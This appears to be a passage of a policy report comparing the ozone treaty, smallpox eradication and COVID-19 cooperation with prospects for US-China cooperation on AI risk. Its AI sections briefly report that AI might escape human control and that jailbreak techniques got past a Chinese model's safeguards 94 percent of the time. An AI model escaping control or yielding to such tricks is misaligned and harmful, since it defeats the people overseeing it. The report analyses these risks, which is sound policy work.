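Members have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that runs the treaty. The chlorine and bromine already in the air will take decades to disappear. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) reports in *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* that ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica have fallen by about a third since their peak around 2000, relative to their level before the hole appeared. In their 2022 scientific assessment, the UN and WMO expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over Antarctica. The full 2026 assessment is due at the end of the year.

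The ozone hole in any single year is a poor guide to long-term recovery. The 2025 hole was among the five weakest since 1992, and its peak ozone loss of 36.7 million tons was about 27 percent below the 1990–2010 average, according to WMO (2026). The 2026 hole was the largest in a decade, at 10.5 million square miles (ABC News' *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026)). The American science agency NOAA (2026) attributes the difference to weather and says the long-term recovery remains on track.

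The Kigali Amendment of 2016 is better evidence of durability, because it came long after the ozone hole had stopped making headlines and dealt with a different danger. Many CFC substitutes were hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that 175 of the treaty's 198 members have ratified the amendment, and that world production and use of HFCs peaked in 2023. It projects that the agreed cuts will avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

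The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, agreed under Presidents Obama and Xi in 2013 to work together on HFCs, and China accepted the Kigali Amendment in 2021. In August 2022 China suspended climate talks with the United States over House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, but the US Senate approved the amendment the following month and the United States ratified it that October. American manufacturers already had HFC substitutes to sell, and Trump had signed a law in 2020 to phase down HFCs. Ratification was therefore hardly a concession to Beijing, which is partly why the dispute did not stop it.

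Members have also paid to keep the arrangement going. In November 2026 they agreed on $695 million for the fund to cover 2027–2029, although nearly half of that was left over from earlier years.

However, the rules exempt chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products, on the assumption that only about 0.5 percent escapes. Reimann and colleagues (2026) estimate that 3.6 percent typically escapes and that production for this purpose is growing. If that continues, emissions would level off around 2045, and ozone would return to its 1980 level in 2073 instead of 2066, according to MIT. To prevent this, members would have to end the exemption, and the companies that benefit from it have not yet needed to look for substitutes.

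### A test of detection

In 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported that emissions of CFC-11, a chemical used to make foam, had risen by about a quarter since 2012. Countries had reported almost no new production since 2006, so somebody was probably making it illegally. Campaigners from the Environmental Investigation Agency then found Chinese foam companies that admitted using it.

A team led by Matthew Rigby used air measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to locate the source. In 2019 it reported that eastern China had emitted about 7,000 tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, or 40 to 60 percent of the global increase. China's government inspected factories, shut down some illegal producers and promised more monitoring, although its inspectors found far less CFC-11 than the measurements implied. By 2019 emissions from eastern China had fallen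 to about their pre-2013 level. Montzka and colleagues concluded in 2021 that the quick response had probably prevented a substantial delay in the ozone layer's recovery.

The episode counts in the treaty's favour. Scientists detected the violation from outside the country responsible, and publicity led to a correction without sanctions. But detection took about six years, and the violators were apparently small private firms trying to save money, so Beijing had little to lose by closing them. A secret government project to build advanced AI would be harder to find, because it would release no gas for a neighbour to measure, and the government would have strong reasons to protect it.

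Even the ozone monitoring network may be getting weaker. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a World Meteorological Organization warning that the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery is disappearing. At their November 2026 meeting, the treaty's members failed to agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations in regions that have too few. They also could not explain why the air contains more HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas, than countries' reports can account for, and only encouraged governments to share data voluntarily.

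### Why AI is harder

The main objection to using the treaty as a model for AI is that CFCs, which were used in products such as refrigerators, gave no country a military or strategic lead. The treaty was lenient where ozone-depleting chemicals had an important military use. Armed forces used halons, gases related to CFCs, to put out fires in tanks and aircraft, and they could keep using existing stocks after production ended.

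There was some rivalry. European governments suspected that American companies wanted a treaty because they were ahead in developing substitutes and hoped to sell them. But a rule that favours the leading country's industry is easier to accept than one that locks in its military advantage, and European firms soon had substitutes of their own.

The Swiss diplomat Thomas Greminger is more hopeful. In *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, first published in the South China Morning Post, he lists ozone among the cases in which states with very different world views dealt with a shared threat. He suggests that a shared perception of danger may be enough to bring Washington and Beijing into talks. The ozone case supports the idea that shared danger can start talks, but the resulting agreement also needed cheap substitutes, payments and a credible threat of trade restrictions.

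A similar trade threat might be possible for AI. Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023 that an international body should certify countries' AI rules, and that members should refuse imports whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified countries. Countries could also withhold advanced chips, which only a few companies can make. The United States already restricts chip sales to China, but it does so to stay ahead. The ozone treaty's trade ban drew countries in because any of them could escape it by joining. A chip embargo would work the same way only if Washington were willing to lift it once China accepted limits, which would mean trusting China with the hardware needed to break those limits.

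A stronger reply is Katzke and Futerman's argument that even the winner of an AI race would probably regret it. If governments believed this, a strategic lead would lose much of its value, and AI would look more like CFCs. The ozone panels did change governments' minds about a danger, but they were measuring ozone loss that had already begun.

Greminger proposes a light framework of shared definitions of extreme risk, minimum safeguards and plans for a collective response. This is closer to the Vienna Convention than to the Montreal Protocol. The convention led to binding limits within 30 months, when chemical companies already believed they could replace CFCs within a few years. The AI equivalent of those substitutes would be systems that gave governments most of the power they expect from superintelligence without the risk of losing control, and no company yet knows how to build them.

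## Smallpox, COVID-19 and the pandemic treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union worked together to wipe out smallpox, a disease that had already stopped spreading in both countries. Forty years later, COVID-19 killed people almost everywhere at once, and within three months the United States and China were blaming each other for it. If fear made rivals cooperate, they should have cooperated more against COVID-19 than against smallpox.

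### A Soviet proposal and American money

Smallpox covered its victims in blisters, and its most common form killed about a third of the people who caught it. The historian Erez Manela, in *A Pox on Your Narrative*, cites an estimate that smallpox killed 300 million people in the twentieth century, more than twice as many as the century's wars.

In 1953 the head of the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, proposed eradicating smallpox. The United States thought the project too expensive and complicated, according to the Science History Institute's *Political Ills*, and the Soviet Union had walked out of the WHO a few years earlier. Two years later the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of the WHO's members, rejected the idea as unrealistic.

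The Soviet Union returned under Nikita Khrushchev, who wanted "peaceful coexistence" with the West. At the 1958 Assembly in Minneapolis, the Soviet deputy health minister, Viktor Zhdanov, opened with a line from Thomas Jefferson and proposed a worldwide campaign to eradicate smallpox. The Soviet Union had stopped smallpox at home by 1936, but travellers still brought hundreds of cases a year across its southern borders. Even countries far from any outbreak had to keep vaccinating everyone, and Zhdanov argued that one joint campaign would cost less than doing that forever. He expected to finish within ten years and offered 25 million doses of vaccine a year.

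The Assembly agreed after what *Re-assessing the Foundations* (Bhattacharya and Campani, 2020) describes as intense negotiation. Very little happened next, because the WHO had committed its money and reputation to an American-backed campaign against malaria, and Washington regarded smallpox as a Soviet project.

The American position changed in 1965. The malaria campaign was failing, and the Vietnam War was damaging the country's image in the developing world. President Johnson promised to help end smallpox within a decade, and in 1966 the Assembly narrowly approved a proper budget. The intensified programme began in 1967, when smallpox was killing about two million people a year. Donald Henderson, an American, ran it from the WHO while the US Centers for Disease Control paid his salary.

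Henderson's teams found that they could stop smallpox without vaccinating everyone, by searching for cases, isolating the patients and vaccinating the people around them. By 1970 the disease had disappeared from 20 countries in West and Central Africa. The work continued through Nigeria's civil war, the 1971 war over Bangladesh and fighting in the Horn of Africa. The last person to catch smallpox naturally was a hospital cook in Somalia, in October 1977. A commission certified the eradication in December 1979, and the Assembly declared it in May 1980.

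*Smallpox Eradication*, a case study by the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that the Soviet Union contributed 1.4 billion vaccine doses between 1958 and 1979 and that the United States spent $32 million. The United States had been paying $15–20 million a year to control smallpox at home, so it recovered the $32 million in about two years.

### Why the Cold War did not stop it

The biology of smallpox helped the eradication campaign most. One vaccination protected a person for years, and the freeze-dried vaccine survived tropical heat. Infected people soon showed visible symptoms, so health workers could show villagers a photograph and ask whether they had seen anything similar. No animal harboured the virus. The same organisation ran a campaign against malaria in the same decade, with more American support, but it failed because mosquitoes carry malaria and the teams could not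 kill enough of them.

The smallpox campaign also had a clear endpoint. Governments could count the countries that still had the disease and stop paying when none did. Barrett and Dannenberg's players cooperated far better when they knew the target. Nobody can define a similar endpoint for AI, since new systems would keep appearing after any safe one.

Neither superpower had much to gain by holding back. Giving vaccine to India did not weaken the Soviet Union, and spending money in Nigeria did not expose the United States to attack. If either had stopped contributing, it would have saved a little money and gone on vaccinating its own people, so in the theory section's terms, the gain from defecting alone was close to zero.

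The rivalry even pushed the work forward. Moscow wanted to challenge American influence in the WHO and show off Soviet medicine, while Washington wanted to win friends in countries that might turn communist. CSIS quotes a Johnson administration official who avoided any talk of brotherhood and spoke "only of hardheaded self-interest". Competing to give the most help is much safer than competing to build the strongest weapon. The AI powers could compete in the same way, for example by offering poorer countries free tools to defend their power grids, but this would not slow the AI race.

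CSIS also credits the WHO for letting each superpower contribute without working under the other, and politicians for giving the doctors freedom. Soviet officials at first objected to an American director, but then told Henderson they had looked into his background and trusted him. When some Soviet vaccine proved ineffective, Henderson raised the problem quietly with his counterparts and they fixed it. CSIS and the Brookings Institution chose the case to find lessons for the United States and China, so they deliberately picked a hopeful example. By CSIS's count, smallpox is the only success in seven attempts to eradicate a human disease.

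### The virus in the freezer

While their doctors cooperated, the two governments continued to suspect each other of preparing to use disease as a weapon. Lev Sandakhchiev, who directed the Siberian laboratory that came to hold Russia's stock of the virus, recalls this suspicion in *We'd Better Think Twice Before Eradicating All Smallpox Virus Stocks*. The suspicion of Moscow was justified, because the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme. Ken Alibek, a senior official in that programme who defected in 1992, said the Soviet military had kept tons of smallpox virus for use in war.

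Eradication made a smallpox weapon more dangerous. Once countries stopped vaccinating, each new generation grew up without protection, so a government that kept the virus gained an advantage it had not had in 1967. The Biological Weapons Convention provided no inspectors to check whether any government had kept it. Countries can therefore succeed completely in joint work against a danger and still have something to hide from each other. Shared research on AI safety faces a serious difficulty of this kind, because a method for controlling powerful systems also makes building them more attractive.

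Russia and the United States still hold the last declared stocks of the smallpox virus. Many other countries have wanted them destroyed since the 1980s. At the 2011 World Health Assembly, an American official told reporters that his government was "very satisfied" to have avoided a call for immediate destruction (The Moscow Times, 2011). The old rivals have usually taken the same side on this question, against countries that have no stocks.

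### What SARS changed

The International Health Regulations, the rules that bind nearly all states to report disease outbreaks, are a better test of whether cooperation lasts after an alarm fades. By the 1990s they covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, and governments often ignored them to protect trade and tourism. The World Health Assembly called for a revision in 1995, but progress was slow for years.

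Then SARS, a new and often fatal lung disease, spread from southern China in late 2002. Chinese officials concealed cases for months. The disease infected about 8,100 people and killed 774 before health workers contained it in July 2003. Governments adopted the revised regulations in May 2005, almost two years later, and they took effect in 2007. Fear of bird flu sustained some of the urgency, but the long preparation also helped, because negotiators already had a draft when SARS struck.

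The new rules cover any event that might become an international emergency. A government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of judging that an event qualifies, and the WHO may act on press reports or other unofficial sources and ask the government to explain. The rules bind 196 parties, including the United States and China, and are still in force two decades after SARS, although they provide for no inspectors or penalties.

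COVID-19 showed both the value and the limits of such rules. On 31 December 2019, WHO staff found an online notice about pneumonia cases in Wuhan. They asked China for details the next day, and officials replied on 3 January. The revised regulations strengthened the WHO's claim to an answer, but the WHO could not force China to give a complete one. A Shanghai team published the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January without official permission, and the authorities closed the team's laboratory the next day. China confirmed only on 20 January that the virus was passing between people.

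Travel restrictions also gave countries a reason not to report what they found. When South African scientists announced the Omicron variant in November 2021, Britain, the European Union and the United States restricted travel from southern Africa within days. A government that discovers a dangerous flaw in its own AI systems might expect similar treatment, and might also worry that reporting it would reveal to a rival what it had built.

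### Pledges and export bans

On 24 January 2020, Trump thanked Xi on Twitter for China's efforts and "transparency". By mid-March, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman had suggested that the US Army brought the virus to Wuhan, and Trump had called it the "Chinese virus". Whatever unity the two governments had shown lasted less than two months and ended just as the disease took hold in the United States.

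The leaders of the G20, a group of large economies that includes both countries, met by video on 26 March. They promised "a united front against this common threat" and said that any emergency trade restrictions should be temporary and proportionate. By late April, the World Trade Organization counted 80 countries and territories that had banned or limited exports of masks, gloves, medicines or other supplies. Germany banned most exports of protective equipment in early March, while its ally Italy was asking European partners for masks. Within weeks, the EU persuaded its members to drop barriers against each other and jointly control exports to the outside world. The EU already had a common market and a body to enforce its rules, and the G20 has neither.

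Weisel and Zultan's distinction between threats to a group and threats to individuals fits these weeks well, because leaders who saw the virus as a danger to their own hospitals kept their supplies.

### COVAX

COVAX was the main attempt to share vaccines. The WHO and two partner organisations set it up in the spring of 2020 so that countries could pool their money, order many vaccines at once, and receive doses in proportion to their populations until each had enough for a fifth of its people. If every country had bought only through COVAX, none could have obtained doses ahead of its turn.

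The richest countries secured their own vaccine supplies before COVAX was in place. Britain and the United States ordered hundreds of millions of doses directly from AstraZeneca in May 2020, and Canada eventually ordered enough to vaccinate its population several times over. The Trump administration refused to join COVAX. China joined in October 2020 but sold or donated most of its exported vaccine through its own deals. In January 2021 the WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that wealthier countries had administered more than 39 million doses, while one of the poorest had administered 25.

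| Date | COVAX's plan | Doses it had delivered |
|---|---|---|
| End of May 2021 | About 240 million | About 80 million |
| End of 2021 | 2 billion | About 900 million |
| End of 2023 | No equivalent target | Nearly 2 billion |

The early shortfall came mainly from India. COVAX depended on the Serum Institute, an Indian company that is the world's largest vaccine maker, and India's government stopped vaccine exports in the spring of 2021 during a severe wave of infections. Any Indian leader would have found it hard to ship vaccine abroad then. Promises to share during an emergency are weak because governments are most tempted to break them when their partners most need the help.

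Gavi, the vaccine alliance that helped run COVAX, estimates that the programme prevented 2.7 million deaths in poorer countries. COVAX was the largest operation of its kind in history, and the United States, which joined under President Biden, became the largest donor of doses. But COVAX delivered about half its doses after the end of 2021. By then, rich countries had already offered boosters and could share generously at little sacrifice, and many people elsewhere had caught the virus.

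### The quarrel over the origin

The shared disease also gave the rivals a new dispute, over where the virus came from. Australia called for an independent inquiry in April 2020, and China soon imposed heavy tariffs on Australian barley. In early 2021 a WHO team visited Wuhan and wrote a joint report with Chinese scientists. The report called a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely", but on the day it was released Tedros said the possibility needed more investigation. China rejected a second phase that would have included audits of laboratories. In 2025 a WHO advisory group found that most of the available evidence pointed to animals, but it could not exclude a laboratory leak, partly because China had not supplied the data the group had requested.

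Trump stopped American payments to the WHO in April 2020 and gave notice of withdrawal that July. Biden cancelled the withdrawal on his first day in office, and Trump renewed it on his first day back, 20 January 2025. *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026), a statement from the US health department (HHS), justifies the decision by accusing the WHO of declaring an emergency too late, praising China despite signs of concealment, and dismissing the idea that scientists had created the virus, even though China had withheld genetic sequences and information about Wuhan's laboratories.

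The complaint about China's data is fair, but it is weaker as a reason for leaving the WHO. The WHO had no power to enter a Chinese laboratory, and by leaving, the United States gave up its vote in the body most likely to gain that power. The statement says Washington will work directly with other countries instead. That may succeed with friendly governments, but China, whose data Washington wanted most, is not one of them.

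### Has the United States left the WHO?

The United States sends the WHO no money or delegates and says it left on 22 January 2026, but the WHO still considers it a member. The WHO's constitution has no provision for leaving, and the United States is the only member that reserved the right to do so, when it joined in 1948. Congress required a year's notice and full payment of dues, and the country still owes about $280 million for 2024–25. Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA’s Voting Rights, Retains Iran’s* reports that members agreed in May 2026 to suspend the American vote from May 2027 if the debt remains unpaid. Argentina gave notice in 2025, and the Assembly likewise declined to recognise its departure, according to Health Policy Watch's *WHO Assembly Declines Argentina’s Withdrawal*.

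This legal distinction has a useful precedent. When the Soviet Union and its allies tried to leave in 1949 and 1950, the WHO called them "inactive members". They returned a few years later without having to reapply, after paying a fraction of what they owed, and Zhdanov made his proposal soon afterwards. An organisation that survives a quarrel and lets a rival return on easy terms may achieve more than one that enforces its rules strictly.

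The American exit has already led the WHO to cut its planned base budget by 21 percent, to $4.2 billion, and lay off nearly a quarter of its staff. China now owes the largest membership fee, but its voluntary donations, the kind that used to make the United States so important, stayed low in 2025, according to The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026).

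### A treaty that nobody can sign

In late 2020 the president of the European Council, Charles Michel, proposed a treaty on pandemics, and a special session of the World Health Assembly opened negotiations in December 2021. Members missed their May 2024 deadline. They adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, after a committee vote of 124 to none with 11 abstentions, including Russia's. China voted for it, and the United States had already left the talks.

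The agreement asks countries to watch for outbreaks where people and animals meet, to spread the ability to make vaccines more widely, and to share pathogens quickly. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would make 20 percent of their output of vaccines, treatments and tests available to the WHO, at least half of it as a donation. But the members left the rules for sharing pathogens and these products to an annex, and Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts pandemic declaration, but not by consensus* (2026) confirms that the agreement cannot open for signature until they finish it. It then needs 60 ratifications to take effect. As of early December 2026 it has no signatories or parties, so it binds no country.

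Negotiators have been working on the annex since July 2025. The poorer countries want to avoid a repeat of 2021, when they shared samples and waited for vaccines. In May 2026 the Assembly gave the talks another year. Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, compares the two plans now on the table:

- The Africa Group's plan leaves samples and genetic data with the country or region that found them. A company would have to sign a binding contract with the WHO to share benefits before it could see them.
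- The European Union's plan joins up the laboratories and databases that already exist, with rules that vary according to the user and the purpose. The Europeans fear that heavy contracts at the start of research would slow it down, burden small firms and drive scientists to get the data elsewhere.

The disagreement is partly about timing. A country hands over a virus in the first days of an outbreak, but the vaccine arrives months later, when the government of the country that makes it has strong reasons to keep it. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that Algeria, speaking for the Africa Group in November, rejected "access by design and benefit by convenience". Binding contracts signed in advance would address this, unless governments stop the shipments, as India did.

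Negotiators have solved a smaller version of the problem before. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples because companies were using them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. Four years later, WHO members agreed on a scheme, still in operation, under which flu vaccine makers promise part of their pandemic output in return for samples. A dispute over fairness led to the agreement, even though there had been no bird flu pandemic.

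Progress on the wider annex has been slow. Some delegations said in September that they saw no reason to hurry, given the stakes (Ramakrishnan, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). In October the UN General Assembly endorsed the agreement in a non-binding declaration by 153 votes to three, with the United States, Israel and Argentina against. After two more weeks of talks in November, the Brazilian co-chair reported considerable progress on access and benefits (News.at, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, 2026). Members repeated that they intend to finish by May 2027.

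### Brief unity or slow gains

The behavior of the United States and China supports the view that COVID-19 produced only brief unity, or none. They were friendly for a few weeks, then competed over vaccines and never agreed on an investigation. Public rallies behind governments mostly faded too, and by the time the treaty was ready, the United States had walked away from it. The timing is also awkward for the view that fear produces cooperation. Governments hoarded supplies while the pandemic was killing millions of people, and they produced their most cooperative document two years after the WHO had ended the emergency.

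That same document supports the opposite reading. It took more than five years from the outbreak to write, and most of the world's governments are still working on it. In 2024 they strengthened the International Health Regulations by adding a formal "pandemic emergency" alert, and the changes took effect in September 2025, though the United States rejected them. They also created a fund at the World Bank to help poorer countries detect outbreaks. They have twice raised their WHO membership fees by 20 percent, the second time in May 2025, when WHO (2025) noted that many were short of money. One would expect these results when an alarm occurs where institutions already exist, as with SARS.

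The gains are real, but they require little sacrifice. Higher fees cost a large economy very little, and an alert level costs nothing. Members have not settled the harder promise, to send vaccine abroad while people at home are still waiting for it. The threat seems to have produced some durable cooperation among the countries that stayed, but it has not done so between the United States and China. China belongs to the group of mostly developing countries that wants equity built into the annex. The United States is absent, so even a finished agreement would leave out the country that developed several of the most effective vaccines.

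## Whether the AI powers see the same danger

During the COVID-19 pandemic, Washington and Beijing could both see people dying of the same virus. No AI accident has yet harmed both countries on that scale, so each government has to judge the danger from warnings, tests and near misses, and the two may judge it differently. If only one of them believes that AI could escape human control, they do not see a common threat, even if the danger is real.

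### What the two leaders say

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. The next day, 13 September, reporters in Ireland asked President Trump about it. According to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), he blamed "negative forces" for "bringing up things that won't happen". "But whoever wins with AI wins," he added. He accepted that AI needed some regulation but named no rules, and suggested that winning would help with the risks.

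Xi Jinping visited the White House eleven days later. He told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent the misuse of AI and maintain human control over it, according to the Chinese state account, Guangming Online's *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026). Trump had just posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) describes the summit as the first time the two leaders had jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

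Trump accepts some precautions. On 29 September he and the heads of the leading American AI companies signed a voluntary accord that includes independent audits and protection against AI systems getting into places they should not (The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026)). But when a reporter asked him that day what a bad actor could do with the technology, he talked about medical discoveries (transcript in Roll Call's *Press Gaggle* (2026)). When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, their positions had barely changed. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, and Xi called again for human control (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)).

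Xi may favor restraint because Chinese companies are behind the American ones, and not because he fears AI more than Trump does. Restraint usually appeals more to the country that is behind. In 1946, the Soviet Union was behind in nuclear weapons and wanted the United States to disarm first. Xi told Trump that the two sides should stop "guarding against each other", and China has long complained about American limits on chip sales. The Chinese account does not mention Xi offering any limits on Chinese AI.

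### The risks each side writes down

Official documents are a better guide to what a government fears than speeches, because officials and engineers have to work with them. China's main list of AI risks comes from TC260, the committee that drafts many of its technical standards for AI, and a new version has come out every September since 2024. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, examined the second version, which covers nearly thirty risks. The drafters worried that terrorists could use AI to learn how to make weapons. In a passage quoted by China Daily, they mention people using AI to "design, manufacture, synthesize and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons". They also recommended that humans keep the final say over AI systems, with "circuit breakers" for extreme situations.

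TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) goes further in its preface. It says that AI is already showing signs of improving itself at an accelerating pace, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction will escape human prediction and control. A few lines later, it calls promoting AI innovation the first priority.

The United States has no single equivalent. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, interprets two presidential directives from June 2026 as a shift toward caution after a period in which companies were relatively unrestricted. According to the House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order of 2 June mainly addresses cybersecurity but also aims to protect American technological advantages from foreign adversaries. States and companies name other dangers. *Evaluating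 AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of company policies, found that the policy of Musk's company xAI covers weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

| Danger | In China | In the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Named, with advice to keep sensitive data out of training | Named by companies; the Treasury secretary wants advanced models kept from terrorists |
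| Cyberattacks | Named, with new stress on automated attacks in 2026 | The main subject of the June order |
| Loss of control | Named, with advice to build in emergency stops | Covered by California's reporting law and some companies; played down by Trump |
| Political content | The main concern of the binding rules | Government testers look for Chinese propaganda in Chinese models |
| The other country | The 2024 list included foreign cut-offs of chips | The June order treats foreign adversaries as a threat to the American lead |

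*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, finds four dangers that recur in many countries' policies: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation and loss of control. It describes loss of control as the most debated of the four. Agreement is firmest on weapons, since hardly any government disputes that danger. But a list of thirty risks reveals little about which ones an official would give something up to prevent.

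### Whether Beijing means it

Sheehan and Singer mostly rejected the suspicion among some Americans that Chinese talk of AI safety is meant for foreigners. TC260 does publish an official English translation of its safety framework, and the drafters mention international cooperation. But the committee released the 2025 version at a domestic cybersecurity event, a week before the UN meetings where China presented a different AI initiative. The first version had also led quickly to Chinese technical standards. The 2026 version came out at the same annual event, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026).

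So the concern looks real, but it is not yet strong enough to prompt much sacrifice. The framework is not binding, and Sheehan and Singer judged that China gave more weight to development than to risk in both words and practice. When the American government tested the Chinese company DeepSeek's model R1-0528 in 2025, the model accepted malicious instructions 12 times more often than leading American models did. Common tricks for getting around a model's safeguards worked 94 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for the American models. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), which Knight and Singer wrote for Foreign Affairs and QOSHE copied, uses these figures to argue that China needs better safety testing of its own before cooperation can achieve much.

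There are signs of improvement. Knight and Singer point to Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that tests leading models for dangerous abilities. In November 2026 the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which covers models that anyone can download. Most of the best downloadable models are Chinese, and a developer cannot recall one after releasing it.

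### AI as a common foe

Friedman argues most boldly that AI should unite the two countries. He developed the argument with Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft research chief, who calls superintelligent machines "a new species". Friedman expects AI to strengthen thieves, hackers and terrorists so much that they will destabilise both countries long before the two could fight a war. He and Mundie want every AI system to contain a "trust adjudicator" that would check each action against the relevant country's laws and then against widely shared moral principles. Mundie has tried using 200 fables from two countries to teach a model simple moral reasoning, and he calls the experiment small but promising.

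Thomas Greminger, in *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, assumes much less. He thinks no responsible country wants a catastrophe, so self-preservation could produce minimum safeguards even if formal regulation fails. Knight and Singer make a more practical case. They point out that someone could use AI to make a pathogen in Dalian, Dallas or Delhi and endanger people everywhere. They propose that America and China discuss how to run safety tests while keeping the results and the most sensitive methods to themselves. The two countries could also discuss the safeguards around a model, such as filters, but not its inner workings.

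They also offer the precedent of He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist who announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of newborn twins. After an international outcry, China punished him and rewrote its rules, which now broadly match European and American ones on paper, though no treaty required this. But China gave up little by forbidding gene-edited babies, and the ban gave no rival an advantage. Countries might also give up little by adopting rules that only prevent terrorists from misusing AI, which is why Knight and Singer's modest plan is more convincing than Friedman's.

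One of Friedman's own examples shows the difficulty. He asks readers to imagine needing a hip replacement when the best one in the world is Chinese and runs on Chinese AI. He would refuse it unless the United States and China had agreed on common rules. But he fears the hip because of who made it, and that fear could just as easily lead Americans to ban Chinese products.

### Fear of the other side's AI

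Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that the United States and China both want to avoid a catastrophe, but that both also value AI as a way to compete, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". Other analysts ABC interviewed expected modest steps at most for now.

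People who take the catastrophe seriously often fear China as well. When Amodei announced his slowdown, he warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, "creating significant national security risk". Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, wanted safeguards so that AI "doesn't run away" but also wanted to keep the American lead, because he thought losing it would threaten national security. As in Katzke and Futerman's example, a person can consistently believe that AI endangers everyone and that it is safer for his own country to build it first. Altman put caution ahead of competition, writing that "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness".

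Under Walt's theory, the United States and China would join forces only if each feared AI more than it feared the other, and neither seems to yet. The strongest evidence is that neither has made the concession it would find hardest. Washington still limits chip sales to China, and Beijing has not offered to slow its companies in return for more chips.

Governments' views of the danger also change quickly. Knight and Singer recall that when the two governments first held formal talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, Washington sent technical experts to discuss safety, while Beijing sent diplomats more interested in chip controls. Two years later, Xi was stressing human control and Trump was resisting limits. An agreement that required both governments to be afraid at the same time might have been impossible in either year.

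### What the two publics think

Surveys have found Americans much more worried about AI than Chinese people for years.

| Survey | What it asked | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Risk Poll, 2019 | Will thinking machines mostly harm people in the next 20 years? | 9% yes | 47% yes (North America) |
| Ipsos, 2024 | Do AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks? | 83% yes | 39% yes |
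| Edelman, late 2025 | Do you trust AI? | 87% yes | 32% yes |

The questions are shortened here, and none is about catastrophe. Ipsos warns that its Chinese respondents are more urban and better educated than the country as a whole. The gap is too large for this sampling difference to explain fully, but some Chinese respondents may also hesitate to criticise a technology their government promotes.

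Americans are still worried about AI. In a Pew Research Center survey in June 2025, 50 percent said the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, and 10 percent said the reverse. In October 2026, AP-NORC reported that most American adults thought AI was developing too fast. Both leaders therefore seem out of step with their publics, since Xi is warning a fairly relaxed Chinese public about AI and Trump is reassuring a worried American one.

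It is less clear whether American voters would support a bargain with China. In a Gallup survey in spring 2025, 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, but 79 percent also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. In a Pew survey that spring, a third of Americans called China an enemy and more than half called it a competitor. A person could consistently hold all these views by wanting American companies to be careful and China to develop AI more slowly.

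The worries that reach American politics are also often local. AsiaOne lists farmland, water and electricity bills among the complaints that Republicans and Democrats share about data centres. A treaty with Beijing would not address these complaints. Foreign pollsters need official permission to conduct surveys in China, and Pew's 2025 survey of attitudes to AI in 25 countries did not include it. Chinese leaders would face less electoral pressure than American leaders to sign an agreement or to leave one.

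### Machines as the outsiders

If people came to see machines as a rival group, they might start to see other humans as part of their own. The psychologists Joshua Conrad Jackson, Noah Castelo and Kurt Gray tested this idea in *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?* (2020), which reports six studies with 3,312 participants. In the first, people who were more anxious about robot workers were less anxious about other human groups. In later studies, participants who were reminded of the growing robot workforce showed less prejudice towards people of other races and religions and were more willing to accept them as leaders or relatives. They also divided pay more equally between groups in a simulated economy. The researchers attributed the effect to what they call panhumanism, a sense that all humans belong together.

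This is the closest laboratory test of Reagan's intuition, with machines in place of aliens. But the robots were fellow workers, not enemies, the participants were not citizens of rival states, and a brief reminder cannot show how long the feeling lasts.

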